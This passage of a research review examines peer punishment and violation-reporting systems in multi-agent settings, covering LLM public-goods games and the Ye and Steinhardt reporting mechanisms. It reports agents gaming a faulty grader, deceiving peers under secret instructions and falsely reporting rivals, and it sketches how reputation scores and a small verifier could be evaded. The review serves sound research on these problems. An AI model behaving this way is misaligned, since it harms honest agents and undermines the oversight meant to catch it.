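Two studies with learning agents come close to testing this. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) tested 2,048 trained pricing agents against nine scripted opponents. One opponent cooperated until the agent undercut its price, then punished it permanently. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the agents had undercut it, and they never returned to cooperation, so most had not learned a strategy that avoided this punishment. But each agent faced one opponent at a time, and the agents' strategies were fixed during the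 test, so the study doesn't show whether they could learn to exploit a mixture.

In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022) let agents learn while facing varied punishers. Each agent chose a role, such as hunter or cleaner, by trial and error. Hunting earned food, while cleaning earned nothing, though the group needed it. A table set how much an agent in one role rewarded or punished an agent in another, so hunters and cleaners could treat the same behaviour differently. The researchers changed the table at random and kept a change if it raised the group's average payoff.

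A table that let learners earn more at the group's expense would tend to score badly, so this search should remove some exploitable rules. The surviving tables redistributed rewards and got agents to take on unpaid roles. But every agent used the same table and could not refuse to apply it. Yaman and colleagues compared their method with groups that could not learn and with learners that cared about others' payoffs, so these comparisons do not show whether varied sanctions did better than uniform ones.

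### Recognising types and finding shared blind spots

A mixture that deters an agent on average may fail if the agent can tell which punishers it is facing. Suppose groups form at random in a large population where half the agents fine 3 for any shortfall and the other half never punish. An agent meets two punishers on average, for an expected fine of 6, so it does best to contribute everything if it can't tell who punishes. An agent that can tell gains an average of 0.5 a round by withholding whenever its group contains at most one punisher, which happens in 5 groups out of 16. If every agent instead fined 1.5, the average fine would be the same, but an agent would never gain by withholding.

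Hiding punishers' identities would prevent this, but shuffling every agent's identifier, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues do, would also hide repeat offenders. A designer would need to conceal who punishes while keeping a record of who breaks the rules. An agent that stayed with the same punishers long enough could still infer their type from how they responded.

Different formulas also can't compensate for something that no punisher observes. If all four rely on the same faulty record of contributions, they will miss the same violations whatever their thresholds. In the shared-sighting example, suppose none of the punishers can see anything in some share b of rounds. The expected fine falls from 5.625 to

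5.625(1 − b)

and withholding everything becomes profitable when b exceeds about 29 per cent. If the agent can recognise these rounds, it withholds in them however rare they are.

### Selection against the costly types

If punishers copy agents that earn more, the mixture may not last. In the mixed-threshold example, suppose offenders contribute 0, 2.5, 5 and 7.5 equally often. The strictest punisher fines all of them, and the most lenient fines only those that contribute nothing. Each fine costs the punisher 0.5, so the strictest spends four times as much as the most lenient. If the strictest adopts the most lenient threshold, the learner's best response falls from 10 to 7.5. If the punisher with a threshold of 7.5 then does the same, the best response falls to 5, and once all four punishers are equally lenient, to 2.5.

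Whether selection removes punishers depends partly on which agents interact. According to *Punish, but not too hard*, costly punishers lose the evolutionary competition when any agent can meet any other, but they can spread when agents interact only with neighbours. In the inspection game, light punishers displaced medium ones at low temptation even on a grid.

A mixture of punishers can also collapse into a single class after it eliminates free-riders. Once free-riders had died out in the model of Chen and colleagues, all contributors earned the same, and the classes replaced one another at random until only one was left. Each class's chance of being the last was proportional to its share when the free-riders disappeared. In the run with two classes, the 60 per cent class had an almost even chance of taking over the grid. It could not resist free-riders without the constant punishers, so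 if it took over, any free-riders that reappeared could spread again.

A designer could hold the share of each type constant, or reimburse the strict punishers so that they earn as much as the lenient ones. Either would preserve the mixture, but would also give a learner as much time as it needed to find any remaining gap.

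## How do language-model agents behave when peers can punish them?

Language-model agents have mostly used punishment less than people do, and some have responded by moving to a group where nobody could punish them. The most detailed evidence comes from a game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran between January and March 2025. Their models all date from 2024 except o3-mini, which came out in January 2025. Related studies from 2026 used different games, so they don't show whether newer models would behave the same way in this one.

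### Choosing between two groups

Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined either a group with sanctions or a group without them, then chose how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pool, which was multiplied by 1.6. Every agent also had another 20 tokens. Members of the sanctioning group could spend these to punish or reward each other. Each token spent took 3 tokens from the member being punished or gave 1 to the member being rewarded. Agents in the other group kept their extra tokens.

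If all seven agents join the same group and contribute everything, each earns 52. If nobody contributes, each earns 40. An agent that withholds all 20 tokens in a group of seven gains 15.4. The other six can deter this by spending one token each on punishment, which takes 18 from that agent in total.

The game follows a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, in which people contributed 18.3 tokens on average and about 93 per cent were in the sanctioning group by the end. The models varied much more:

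| Model | Average contribution | Choices of the sanctioning group | Contributions of 5 or less | Punishments per reward | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 99.62% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 58.86% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 98.48% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.71 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.52% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.07 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 70.48% | 29.52% | 0.88 | 36.95 |
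| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.47 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 42.86% | 7.24% | 0.22 | 43.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 47.62% | 51.43% | 0.08 | 43.49 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.00% | 69.33% | 0.60 | 39.83 |

These are averages over five runs, except for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, which had one run each.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often fail to sustain cooperation. This fits the two o1 models but fits o3-mini at medium effort less well, since its agents always joined the sanctioning group and never free-rode. In a published transcript, one of these o3-mini agents contributed 10, half its endowment, in every round and punished nobody because everyone else also contributed 10. Punishers that treat current behaviour as the norm can keep contributions at that level,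 but they won't raise them. Each agent then earns 46 instead of the 52 it would earn if everyone contributed their full endowment.

Punishment doesn't seem to explain Llama's high contributions either. Its agents rewarded far more than they punished, whereas people in the 2006 experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. Llama agents contributed 18.80 on average when the researchers cut the fine for each token from 3 to 1, and 18.47 when the researchers instead tripled the cost of punishing. Each variation was run once.

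Rewards only move tokens between agents, but each token spent on punishment also removes three from the punished agent, destroying four in total. The o1-mini agents and the high-effort o3-mini agents ended up with fewer than the 40 tokens they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

### Leaving to avoid fines

One o1-mini agent joined the sanctioning group in the first round to encourage contributions, and contributed 10. It reported a payoff of about −10.7, which it blamed on punishment by the other members. If they had also contributed 10 each, it would have had 46 before sanctions. In that case, fines took at least 37 even if the agent spent all 20 of its own sanctioning tokens, while contributing 10 instead of 20 had saved it only 7.7.

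The agent moved to the group without sanctions in round 2 and contributed nothing. In rounds 3 and 6 it gave the earlier punishment as a reason to stay there. The fines would have dropped out of its five-round history after round 6, but the prompt also repeated the reasons the agent had given in those rounds, so the agent could preserve a lesson by restating it.

Heavier fines cannot deter an agent from free-riding outside the sanctioning group, because the fines don't apply there. An agent that contributes nothing in the group without sanctions earns at least 40. If five other agents in that group contribute 10 each at first, it earns 53.3, which is more than it would earn under full cooperation. Its payoff falls back to 40 once they stop contributing.

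To attract the agent back, the sanctioning group has to offer it more than 40. If the agent would be the seventh member, contribute everything, and be neither fined nor rewarded, the other six have to contribute more than 11.25 on average for it to earn that much. When agents can leave, the group has to meet the deterrence condition and also make complying earn more than leaving. Fining an agent that already contributes half its endowment makes the second requirement harder to meet.

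It is uncertain how many agents left for this reason. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the reasons agents gave for choosing a group. Among o1-mini agents, avoiding punishment or retaliation came up in only 7.4 per cent of choices, about the same as the 6.1 per cent among the most cooperative models. Risk came up in 36.7 per cent, a wish to keep things simple in 27.3 per cent and explicit free-riding in 20.4 per cent. The 7.4 per cent figure could be too low, because GPT-4o may have classified agents that compared their earnings before and after a fine only as maximising their payoff, a reason it found in 94.5 per cent of choices.

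Agents' stated reasons also don't always match their behaviour. One o1-preview agent argued for contributing all 20 tokens and then contributed 10. Changing the fine is a more direct test. In the single run with the weaker fine, o1-mini agents chose the sanctioning group 35 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent under the stronger fine. The increase is consistent with fines driving agents away, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

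The o1-preview agent in the transcripts left the sanctioning group in round 4 for a different reason. It could be sure of 40 tokens outside, while its earnings inside depended on what others did. It later returned because members who contributed and rewarded one another were earning more. In round 14 it noticed that if it were the group's only member, it would get back all 32 tokens from a contribution of 20, for a total of 52, and nobody could punish it.

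The calculation is correct, although the advantage disappears if a second member joins, because each token contributed then returns only 0.8. It also means that leaving was not always the best response. When the sanctioning group was empty and everyone outside it had stopped contributing, an agent could have gained 12 by joining it alone. In this case, the o1-preview agent worked out an advantage from the rules, without trial and error.

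### Punishment that lowers contributions

In the 2006 experiment people could choose whether to live with sanctions, while other studies compare the same game with and without them. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that costly punishment lowered contributions in four of the nine models where the comparison was possible. The models that punished most also had the largest falls in contributions, with a correlation of −0.84. The correlation alone can't show whether punishment caused the fall or agents punished more because contributions were already falling.

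One possible explanation is that models punish the wrong agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, in groups of four over ten rounds. A punishment token again took 3 from its target. In the final round, agents contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens less when they could punish, whereas participants in the human experiments contributed about 12 tokens more.

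At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more also received more punishment. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each extra token contributed was associated with 0.62 more punishment. But the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, tended to punish low contributors, and its contributions didn't rise either, so punishing the wrong agents can be only part of the reason contributions didn't rise. Teo treats these results as a secondary observation because targeting did not change consistently with model size.

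Teo also found almost no link between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. That is weak evidence against retaliation, because agents were never told who had punished them. Wolff's retaliators, which fine their punishers until the punishment stops, would have had no way to choose a target.

By contrast, *Bias Cascade* (2026) reports that agents punished in every run and that final contributions were always higher than without punishment. Contributions stayed higher after the initial fines even though no agent punished again. Peer punishment can evidently raise contributions among language models, but a designer can't assume that it will.

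In a version without punishment, Teo told the agents when they had reached the final round, but they did not contribute less. To exploit late fines, an agent would have to notice that the last round is safe. According to Teo, Affonso's 2026 benchmark of 25 models found defection in the last round, so the lack of defection here may be a limitation of the Qwen models.

### Strategies written into the prompt

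Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, told their agents how to behave. Eight agents running Llama-3-70B met in two groups of four for meals and split the bill, so ordering the expensive meal was a form of free-riding. Each agent's prompt contained one of four strategies:

- Easy-going cooperators always order the cheap meal and never punish.
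- Cooperator-punishers order the cheap meal and punish those who don't.
- Moralists do the same, and also punish agents that fail to punish.
- Reluctant cooperators order the expensive meal until someone punishes them, and then order the cheap one for good.

The agents always ordered as their strategy required and punished very reliably. This shows that the model could follow a strategy, not that it would choose to punish. Nor did the agents decide for themselves when to change strategy. After each meal, an agent compared its payoff π_A with the payoff π_B of a randomly chosen agent, and copied that agent's strategy with probability

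1 / (1 + e^(π_A − π_B))

If the other agent had earned 3 more, the probability was 95 per cent. The mix of strategies emerged from this formula, and the size of the fines emerged only in the two runs where the researchers left it to the model.

In the two runs where the model set the fines, reluctant cooperators took over. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues suggest that the model set fines too low to make their strategy unprofitable. When the prompt specified a fine of 3 or 6, at a cost of 1 to the punisher, moralists and cooperator-punishers displaced the reluctant cooperators. Moralists took over completely at a fine of 6 but not 3 in one population, and at 3 but not 6 in the other. Once nobody free-rides, moralists and cooperator-punishers earn the same, so chance decides which type spreads. The study had only six runs of ten meals each, one for each combination of population and fine setting.

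No way of evading punishment could have appeared in this simulation, because the only strategy that free-rides, the reluctant cooperator, stops permanently after being punished once.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) had six agents play eight rounds of a public goods game in which they could pledge contributions, inspect one another and vote on penalties. One agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, had secret instructions to promise high contributions, give less and falsely accuse honest agents. It contributed less than it had pledged in every round. A current model can thus keep up a deceptive strategy for a whole game, though in this case the strategy came from the prompt.

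*Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) comes closer to letting free-riders adapt. Three cooperators and three free-riders play 20 rounds, and an agent can give up 0.3 to take 1 from another. Written instructions for the two sides evolve against each other, so the agents' behaviour can change even though the underlying model does not. But the punishers' instructions change too, so the free-riders never face a fixed rule. Each side's score also depends on how well the common pool is used and on free-riding within the side, so selection does not simply favour whatever earns a free-rider the most.

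### Protest without sanctions

Agents may also try to enforce a norm without being given a way to punish. Google DeepMind set 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on 71 mathematical problems, with a shared message board, private messages and a library of accepted solutions. The prompt forbade cheating. According to Clark's summary of DeepMind's paper in the newsletter *Import AI 472*, the agents had solved 37 problems in just under an hour when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes, the group used the flaw to get solutions to the remaining 34 accepted.

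Nine per cent of the agents exploited the flaw, and another 5 per cent did so after hesitating. Twenty-four per cent refused and objected, and 62 per cent never noticed. The objectors warned others, complained on the message board and filed bug reports, and several proposed technical fixes. One stopped working on proofs until the organisers restored fair conditions. Another asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheaters and reopen the problems.

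None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody was monitoring the complaints channel at the time, and agents could not dispute a solution, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it. All agents could see the submissions, so observation was not the main obstacle, and the objectors outnumbered the cheaters. A boycott here is weaker than peer punishment because the boycotting agent gives up its own chance of credit, takes nothing from the cheater and leaves it with one fewer competitor.

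The organisers had threatened to detect any cheating and give it zero credit. Even if they had done so, the cheater would only have lost what it gained by cheating. For an agent that could not solve a problem honestly, cheating would still have been worthwhile on average if it took little effort and had any chance of escaping detection. Some agents hesitated at first, then decided the threat was a bluff after seeing invalid solutions accepted. Others gave up on honest work because cheaters kept claiming problems first, and a problem left the pool as soon as anyone claimed it.

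DeepMind's researchers recommend graduated sanctions and a way to resolve disputes, though agents can also use a channel for accusations to make false ones. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper, warns that sanctions can set off chains of further punishment and argues that they should be proportional and reversible. The o1-mini agent that left after one round of heavy fines illustrates the need for proportion. The position paper proposes testing models together with the institutions they work in, and varying who belongs to the group, who enforces the rules and how agents can make amends after breaking one.

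### No free-rider trained against a known rule

These studies cannot show how well a language model would exploit a fixed punishment rule, because none trained a free-rider against such a rule that it knows. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, the punishers were models that made a new decision each round about whom to fine, and the prompt gave no agent a goal. DeepMind's agents did adapt, but to a faulty grader rather than to peers who could punish them.

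Researchers could use the five-agent example to test whether a language model exploits a fixed punishment rule. Four scripted agents would punish by the threshold rule, against which the best response is to contribute exactly 5. The model would play the fifth agent, with instructions to earn as much as possible. If it finds that response only when the prompt states the rule, the difficulty lies in learning from fines. If it fails even then, researchers could train it on the same game by reinforcement learning and see whether it learns to exploit the rule.

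## What happens when agents abuse a system for reporting violations?

When agents can have others removed by reporting them, some report competitors that have broken no rule. This resembles antisocial punishment, except that the accuser gives up nothing because the system imposes the penalty. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) shows how false reports ruined a simple reporting system and tests four replacements. The most consistent one keeps a reliability score for each reporter and subtracts more from it for each additional false report.

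### Three competitive environments

Ye and Steinhardt placed language-model agents in three simulated environments:

- In the marketing environment, each agent advertises a product with one post per round. Each of 64 simulated users picks one post or abstains, and an agent's reward is the number of users who pick its post. The norms are adapted from Meta's advertising policies and forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
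- In the chatbot environment, agents meet in random pairs and answer the same user request. Five simulated users vote, and the winner earns 1. The norms are adapted from OpenAI's usage policies.
- In the fishing environment, agents share a lake that holds up to 3,000 fish. Each agent can take up to 100 per round, and its reward is its catch. If fewer than 100 fish remain, the fishery collapses and nobody earns anything more. The norms require sustainable fishing and honest reporting.

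Half of the agents in each simulation were good, meaning the researchers had set them up to comply, and half were bad. Each simulation lasted 15 rounds, and the researchers ran each setting with eight random seeds. In every round, an agent could report any number of others, with a written reason for each. The researchers told agents in the prompt that reporting violations was every agent's responsibility and that a report could get its target banned. Agents saw who had been banned, but not who had reported whom.

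The researchers made bad agents in two ways. First, they fine-tuned Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model, on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to reporting. Training on such narrow harmful data can make a model misbehave more broadly. Second, they gave a reasoning version of the model one of three hostile prompts. The mildest told the agent to win at all costs and ignore ethical constraints, but did not mention enforcement. The second suggested using the enforcement system to eliminate competitors, and the third named the report action as the way to do it.

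### False reports against competitors

The simplest mechanism, Naive, removes every agent that anyone reports. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the fine-tuned bad agents filed mostly false reports, and Naive removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Because an agent could report everyone at once, a single false reporter could in principle have emptied the environment in one round.

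Some agents stated their motive in their reasoning. One marketer reported another because their products competed directly and it considered eliminating competition a good thing. Bad agents also sent private messages, for example asking others to report a third agent or, in the fishing environment, threatening to report competitors.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B, a model from a different family. Reporting also depended on the amount of fine-tuning. In the marketing environment, agents trained on 1,000 examples filed no reports. Between 10,000 and 20,000 examples, bad agents filed more false reports and good agents filed more accurate ones.

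The rate of false reporting did not depend on the number of competitors. If 16 equally popular marketers share 64 votes, each gets 4, and removing a rival raises this to about 4.27. With 64 marketers, removing one raises each remaining agent's share from 1 to only about 1.02. An agent that calculated its gain would therefore have more reason to falsely report a rival in the smaller group. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that false reports may help an agent at any level of competition, or that current models cannot adjust their strategy to it.

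The chatbot results may overstate how readily agents think of abusing reports. In early trials, agents seldom reported anyone, so the researchers added a reminder to the prompt. It told all agents to think about how to improve their leaderboard position and, in the same sentence, about whether their last opponent had violated a norm. The marketing prompt had no such reminder, but agents abused reports there too.

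### Why false reports were less common in fishing

Fine-tuned agents mostly filed accurate reports in the fishing environment, so Naive removed bad agents faster and kept more good ones. One likely reason is that overfishing harms everyone else who uses the lake. The lake replaces at most 225 fish per round, about 11 for each of 20 agents. An agent that takes 100 fish uses almost half of the 225, and removing it saves about nine times as many fish as removing an agent that takes only its share. In the marketing environment, by contrast, a compliant rival takes votes just as a deceptive one does.

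Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, give a formal version of this reasoning. In their model, a speaker tells a receiver whether a third agent, the target, cooperates or defects. The speaker's payoff depends on what happens to the other two:

V_r × (receiver's payoff) + V_t × (target's payoff)

Here V_r and V_t measure how far the speaker's interests go along with those of the receiver and the target. They are negative if the speaker gains when the other agent loses. Suppose the receiver punishes anyone it believes to be a defector, which costs the receiver c and the target γ. The speaker does better by telling the truth about a defector if

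−V_r c > V_t γ

and by telling the truth about a cooperator if

V_r c > −V_t γ

If the receiver loses nothing by punishing, as when a platform bans an account, c is zero and only V_t matters. A speaker with a negative V_t should then accuse the target whether or not the accusation is true. The model assumes that the receiver believes everything it hears, and Naive likewise acts on every report.

Marketers have a negative V_t towards all their rivals. In the fishing environment, V_t is strongly negative towards agents that overfish but only slightly so towards those that show restraint, so a purely selfish agent would still gain a little by removing the restrained agents. Agents with the mildest hostile prompt behaved this way, reporting so indiscriminately that the fishing simulation collapsed within three rounds. The fine-tuned agents had no instruction to win at all costs, and may have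 reported only the agents whose removal would clearly benefit them.

Overfishing is also easy to see, because every agent's catch is public. Even random accusations would often have been right. A stronger judge that examined sampled transcripts found violations by 70 per cent of the fishing agents, compared with 62 per cent in the chatbot environment and 38 per cent in marketing. The high violation rate can't be the whole explanation, though, because fine-tuned agents filed mostly false reports in the chatbot environment, where violations were nearly as common.

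### Checking reports and removing false reporters

The second mechanism, Checked, passes every report to a verifier, the small language model Qwen3-0.6B. The verifier scores the report 0, 0.5 or 1 based on the norms, the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's reason. The system removes the accused only if the score is 1. This filters out many false reports, but checking each one still uses computation, and a false reporter can try again in the next round without penalty.

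Backfire, the third mechanism, removes the reporter if the verifier rejects its report. The marketing example shows how strongly this should discourage an agent that compares its options. With 16 equally popular marketers, a successful false report gains the reporter 0.27 votes a round, while a rejected one loses it all 4. If q is the probability that the verifier accepts the report, filing it is worthwhile only if

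0.27q > 4(1 − q)

which requires q to be above about 94 per cent. Under Checked, any chance of success would have been enough.

The same calculation applies to honest reports. A marketer that reports a real violation also gains 0.27 votes if the verifier accepts the report and loses 4 if the verifier rejects it. A self-interested agent would therefore stay silent unless it expected the verifier to accept at least 94 per cent of such reports. Good agents that report anyway are likely to be removed eventually. If the verifier rejects one in ten of an agent's reports, the agent has a 21 per cent chance of surviving 15 reports.

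Ye and Steinhardt identify this as Backfire's weakness, since a single mistake draws the same penalty as a series of deliberate lies.

### Scoring each reporter's reliability

RepVote, the fourth mechanism, replaces removal of the reporter with a loss of influence. Every agent has a reliability score that starts at 2/3. The mechanism works as follows:

1. When an agent reports another, its reliability is added to the accused agent's suspicion score.
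2. Once that score reaches 2/3, the verifier examines the accused, and the system removes it if the verifier confirms a violation.
3. The reliability of everyone who contributed to the score then rises or falls with the verdict, and the suspicion score returns to zero.

A single report from a new agent triggers a check. After one false report, the agent's reliability drops to 1/2, and a check then requires a second report from the same agent or another one. The system therefore uses fewer resources checking reports from agents with a poor record.

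If v is the number of an agent's reports that the verifier has confirmed and f is the number it has rejected, reliability is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + φ(f))

where φ(f) is the penalty for false reports. The constants 2 and 3 come from the paper's prior, which treats a new agent as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one. RepVote uses a symmetric penalty, φ(f) = f, so a false report counts for as much as a valid one.

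If a system measures an agent's reliability by the share of its reports that are valid, the agent can gain trust with valid reports and use it to cover false ones, which Ye and Steinhardt call reputation laundering. An agent that files two valid reports for every false one can keep its reliability at 2/3 indefinitely. Bad agents can file valid reports wherever there are other violators.

An asymmetric penalty makes each false report count k times as much, so that φ(f) = kf. Laundering then requires more valid reports, but it remains possible. EscRepVote, the fifth mechanism, makes the first false report count k times, the second 2k times, the third 3k times, and so on, much as some adjustable fines rise with each repeat offence. The total penalty is

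φ(f) = k × f(f + 1) / 2

Suppose an agent has filed ten valid and ten false reports, and k is 3, the paper's default. Its reliability is 12/23 under symmetric updating and 12/43 under asymmetric updating. Under escalating penalties, the ten false reports add 165 to the denominator, so its reliability falls to 12/178.

| Penalty | Reliability after 10 valid and 10 false reports | Share of false reports that an agent can sustain at a reliability of 2/3 | Valid reports needed to offset 10 false ones |
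|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric (RepVote) | 0.52 | 1 in 3 | 20 |
| Asymmetric | 0.28 | 1 in 7 | 60 |
| Escalating (EscRepVote) | 0.07 | None | 330 |

The advantage of escalation grows with the number of reports. An agent that files 15 reports and wants to end with a reliability of at least 2/3 can include five false ones under symmetric updating, two under asymmetric updating and one under escalation. With 300 reports, the figures are 100, 42 and 9.

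Even with laundering, a false report still has to get past the verifier, but a good record gives the agent more attempts. If the verifier wrongly confirms one false report in ten, an agent with 100 attempts can expect to remove ten innocent agents. Each wrongly confirmed report also counts as valid and raises the agent's reliability.

### How the five mechanisms performed

To compare the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt plotted the share of violators removed against the share of compliant agents removed as each simulation progressed. They then divided the area under this curve by the area under the curve for random removal over the same range. Random removal scores 1, and a mechanism that always removed three times as large a share of violators as of compliant agents would score 3.

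| Environment | Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing | Told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing | Abuse suggested | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing | Abuse instructed | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
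| Chatbot | Told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot | Abuse suggested | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot | Abuse instructed | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing | Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishing | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishing | Abuse suggested | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing | Abuse instructed | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

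EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and in the other it missed second place by 0.01. Its lowest score was 1.77, while every other mechanism scored below 1.3 at least once. A designer who doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect therefore has good reason to choose it.

Backfire scored highest in five of the six settings where the prompt suggested or demanded abuse, reaching 6.83 in one of them. It also had the worst score in the table, 0.72 against fine-tuned chatbots, which is worse than random removal. It does well when bad agents file so many false reports that they are removed, but it also removes good agents that make mistakes. Its success also depends on abusers that keep filing false reports despite the penalty. An agent that understood the rule would stop, and Backfire would then have to catch it by other means.

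EscRepVote never removes an agent for filing a false report. It can remove a bad agent only if others report it for violating a norm, so it often removed violators more slowly than Backfire. But in the marketing environment with the mildest hostile prompt, the two removed the same share of violators by the end, and Backfire removed about twice the share of compliant agents.

Reliability scores often reduced the amount of checking as well. EscRepVote used less computation for verification than Checked in 8 of the 12 settings, with the lowest figure being 63 per cent of Checked's. But in one setting where agents were explicitly told to abuse reports, it used 71 per cent more than Checked.

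Small differences between scores may not mean much. When the researchers later varied k, they reran the default version of EscRepVote with only four seeds. Its score against fine-tuned marketers was 3.40, up from 2.76 with eight seeds, and its score against chatbots told to win was 3.13, down from 3.93. Other values of k scored higher than the default in three of nine settings, but in no consistent pattern, and k = 1 never scored highest.

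A designer also can't tell from the score how many violators remain. A mechanism that eventually removes every compliant agent cannot score above 2, even if it removes all the violators first, while one that removes few agents of either kind can score much higher.

A language model, GPT-5 mini, decided which agents counted as violators. In the sampled transcripts, the stronger judge found violations by 13 per cent of the marketers, 28 per cent of the chatbots and 37 per cent of the fishing agents that GPT-5 mini had cleared. Some of the removals counted as mistakes may therefore have been correct, especially in the fishing environment.

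### Honest reporters that make mistakes

Escalating penalties also punish honest reporters who keep making mistakes. In an appendix, Ye and Steinhardt prove that under EscRepVote, the reliability of any agent with a constant share of false reports approaches zero, however small that share is and whatever the reason the reports were false. This happens because valid reports add to the score in proportion to their number, while the penalty for false reports grows with the square of their number.

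The table shows how long this takes when an honest agent's errors are evenly spaced.

| Share of reports that the verifier rejects | Error that first takes reliability below 2/3 | Reports filed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33rd | 3,300 |
| 5% | 6th | 120 |
| 10% | 3rd | 30 |
| 20% | 1st | 5 |

In simulations of 15 rounds, few honest agents would have filed enough reports for this to matter, so its effect would barely show in the published scores. On a platform that ran for months, the most active reporters would lose influence first. An agent that has filed 200 reports with ten errors has a reliability of 0.54, less than the 0.67 of a newcomer that has never reported anyone.

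A false report does more immediate damage when it comes early. If an agent's first report is false, its reliability falls to 1/3, and it needs six valid reports to recover. But its record improves only when the verifier examines an agent it has reported, and a single report from it no longer triggers an examination. It must repeat the accusation in the next round or wait for another agent to make the same one.

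The verifier can also mark a correct report as invalid. It has access to only three rounds of actions, and a report counts as valid only if it scores 1. An agent that correctly reports an older or borderline violation may therefore lose reliability.

A fixed asymmetric penalty harms honest reporters less. With k = 3, an agent that errs in 10 per cent of its reports and one that lies in 10 per cent both settle at a reliability of 0.75, and the verifier's verdicts alone do not show which is which. Deleting old errors from the record would help honest agents recover, but a dishonest agent could then space out its false reports, like the free-rider that waits for its last violation to drop out of the punishers' memory.

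Wu and colleagues explain why it may be risky to treat false reports as errors that occur at a low, constant rate. In models that do so, reputation can usually still support cooperation. But if agents benefit from lying, more of them will lie, so a system that copes with the present rate of false reports may fail later. Escalating penalties protect against that growth but harm honest agents that report often. A designer could reduce this harm by using a more accurate verifier, or by escalating penalties only when an agent's error rate is well above that of similar reporters.

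### What an adaptive agent could still exploit

Ye and Steinhardt did not train bad agents against any of the improved mechanisms. The agents could adapt only by reasoning about the last five rounds, and they never learned whether the verifier had confirmed their reports. The results show that EscRepVote withstands agents that abuse reports without knowing how the system will respond. An agent that knew the formula, or could learn it over many simulations, might find several weaknesses.

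An agent with low reliability could, for example, return under a new name and start again with a reliability of 2/3. No agent could do this in the simulations because the set of agents was fixed.

An agent with low reliability may also be able to trigger an examination by repeating the same accusation, because suspicion scores add up over time and the total only has to reach 2/3. If the verifier has rejected an agent's reports twice and never confirmed one, its reliability is 1/6, and it would need to accuse the same rival for four rounds. Low reliability therefore delays a false reporter but doesn't stop it. The same delay can make an honest agent's report count as false if the agent has the same record, because the verifier sees only three rounds and a single violation will have dropped out of them by the fourth report.

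A violator could also discredit its accusers by behaving in ways that looked suspicious but that the verifier would score at 0.5. Every agent that reported this behaviour would lose influence, and the violator could then commit a clear violation when few reliable accusers were left.

The verifier is probably the easiest part to attack. It has 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 80 billion for the agents it judges, and its prompt includes a justification written by the accuser. An agent could learn which wording gets false reports confirmed. The prompt also includes the accused agent's own posts, so a violator could add text meant to produce a verdict of no violation. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated adversary could target the verifier and that they did not test this. A reliability score offers no protection against such attacks, because it depends on the same verdicts.

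The division into good and bad agents also matters, because the good agents did not start filing false reports when these proved profitable, whereas self-interested agents might. An agent that broke a norm once in 15 rounds counted as a violator, just like one that broke a norm every round. Removal is a severe penalty for a single violation, and the paper suggests temporary suspensions or reduced visibility instead. These would do less harm to wrongly accused agents, but would also give violators less reason to comply.

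None of the five mechanisms rewards an agent for reporting. Under EscRepVote, an agent that never reports keeps its reliability of 2/3, avoids any risk of error and still benefits when others get violators removed. If agents were more self-interested than the good ones in these simulations, this second-order free-riding would leave fewer reports to act on. Ye and Steinhardt propose small bonuses for accurate reports or compulsory reviews of randomly chosen agents, though agents could abuse each in a different way. A bonus, for instance, would make valid reports more attractive to an agent that wanted to build up trust before lying.

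### Gossip without removal

False reports do less damage when no single decision can remove the accused. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that could only talk about one another. In their main game, one agent decides whether to give up an amount c so that another gains a larger amount, b. No pair meets twice, so the recipient can't return the favour or retaliate. It sends a public message about the donor in one of five tones. Later donors can read these messages and refuse to help agents with a bad reputation.

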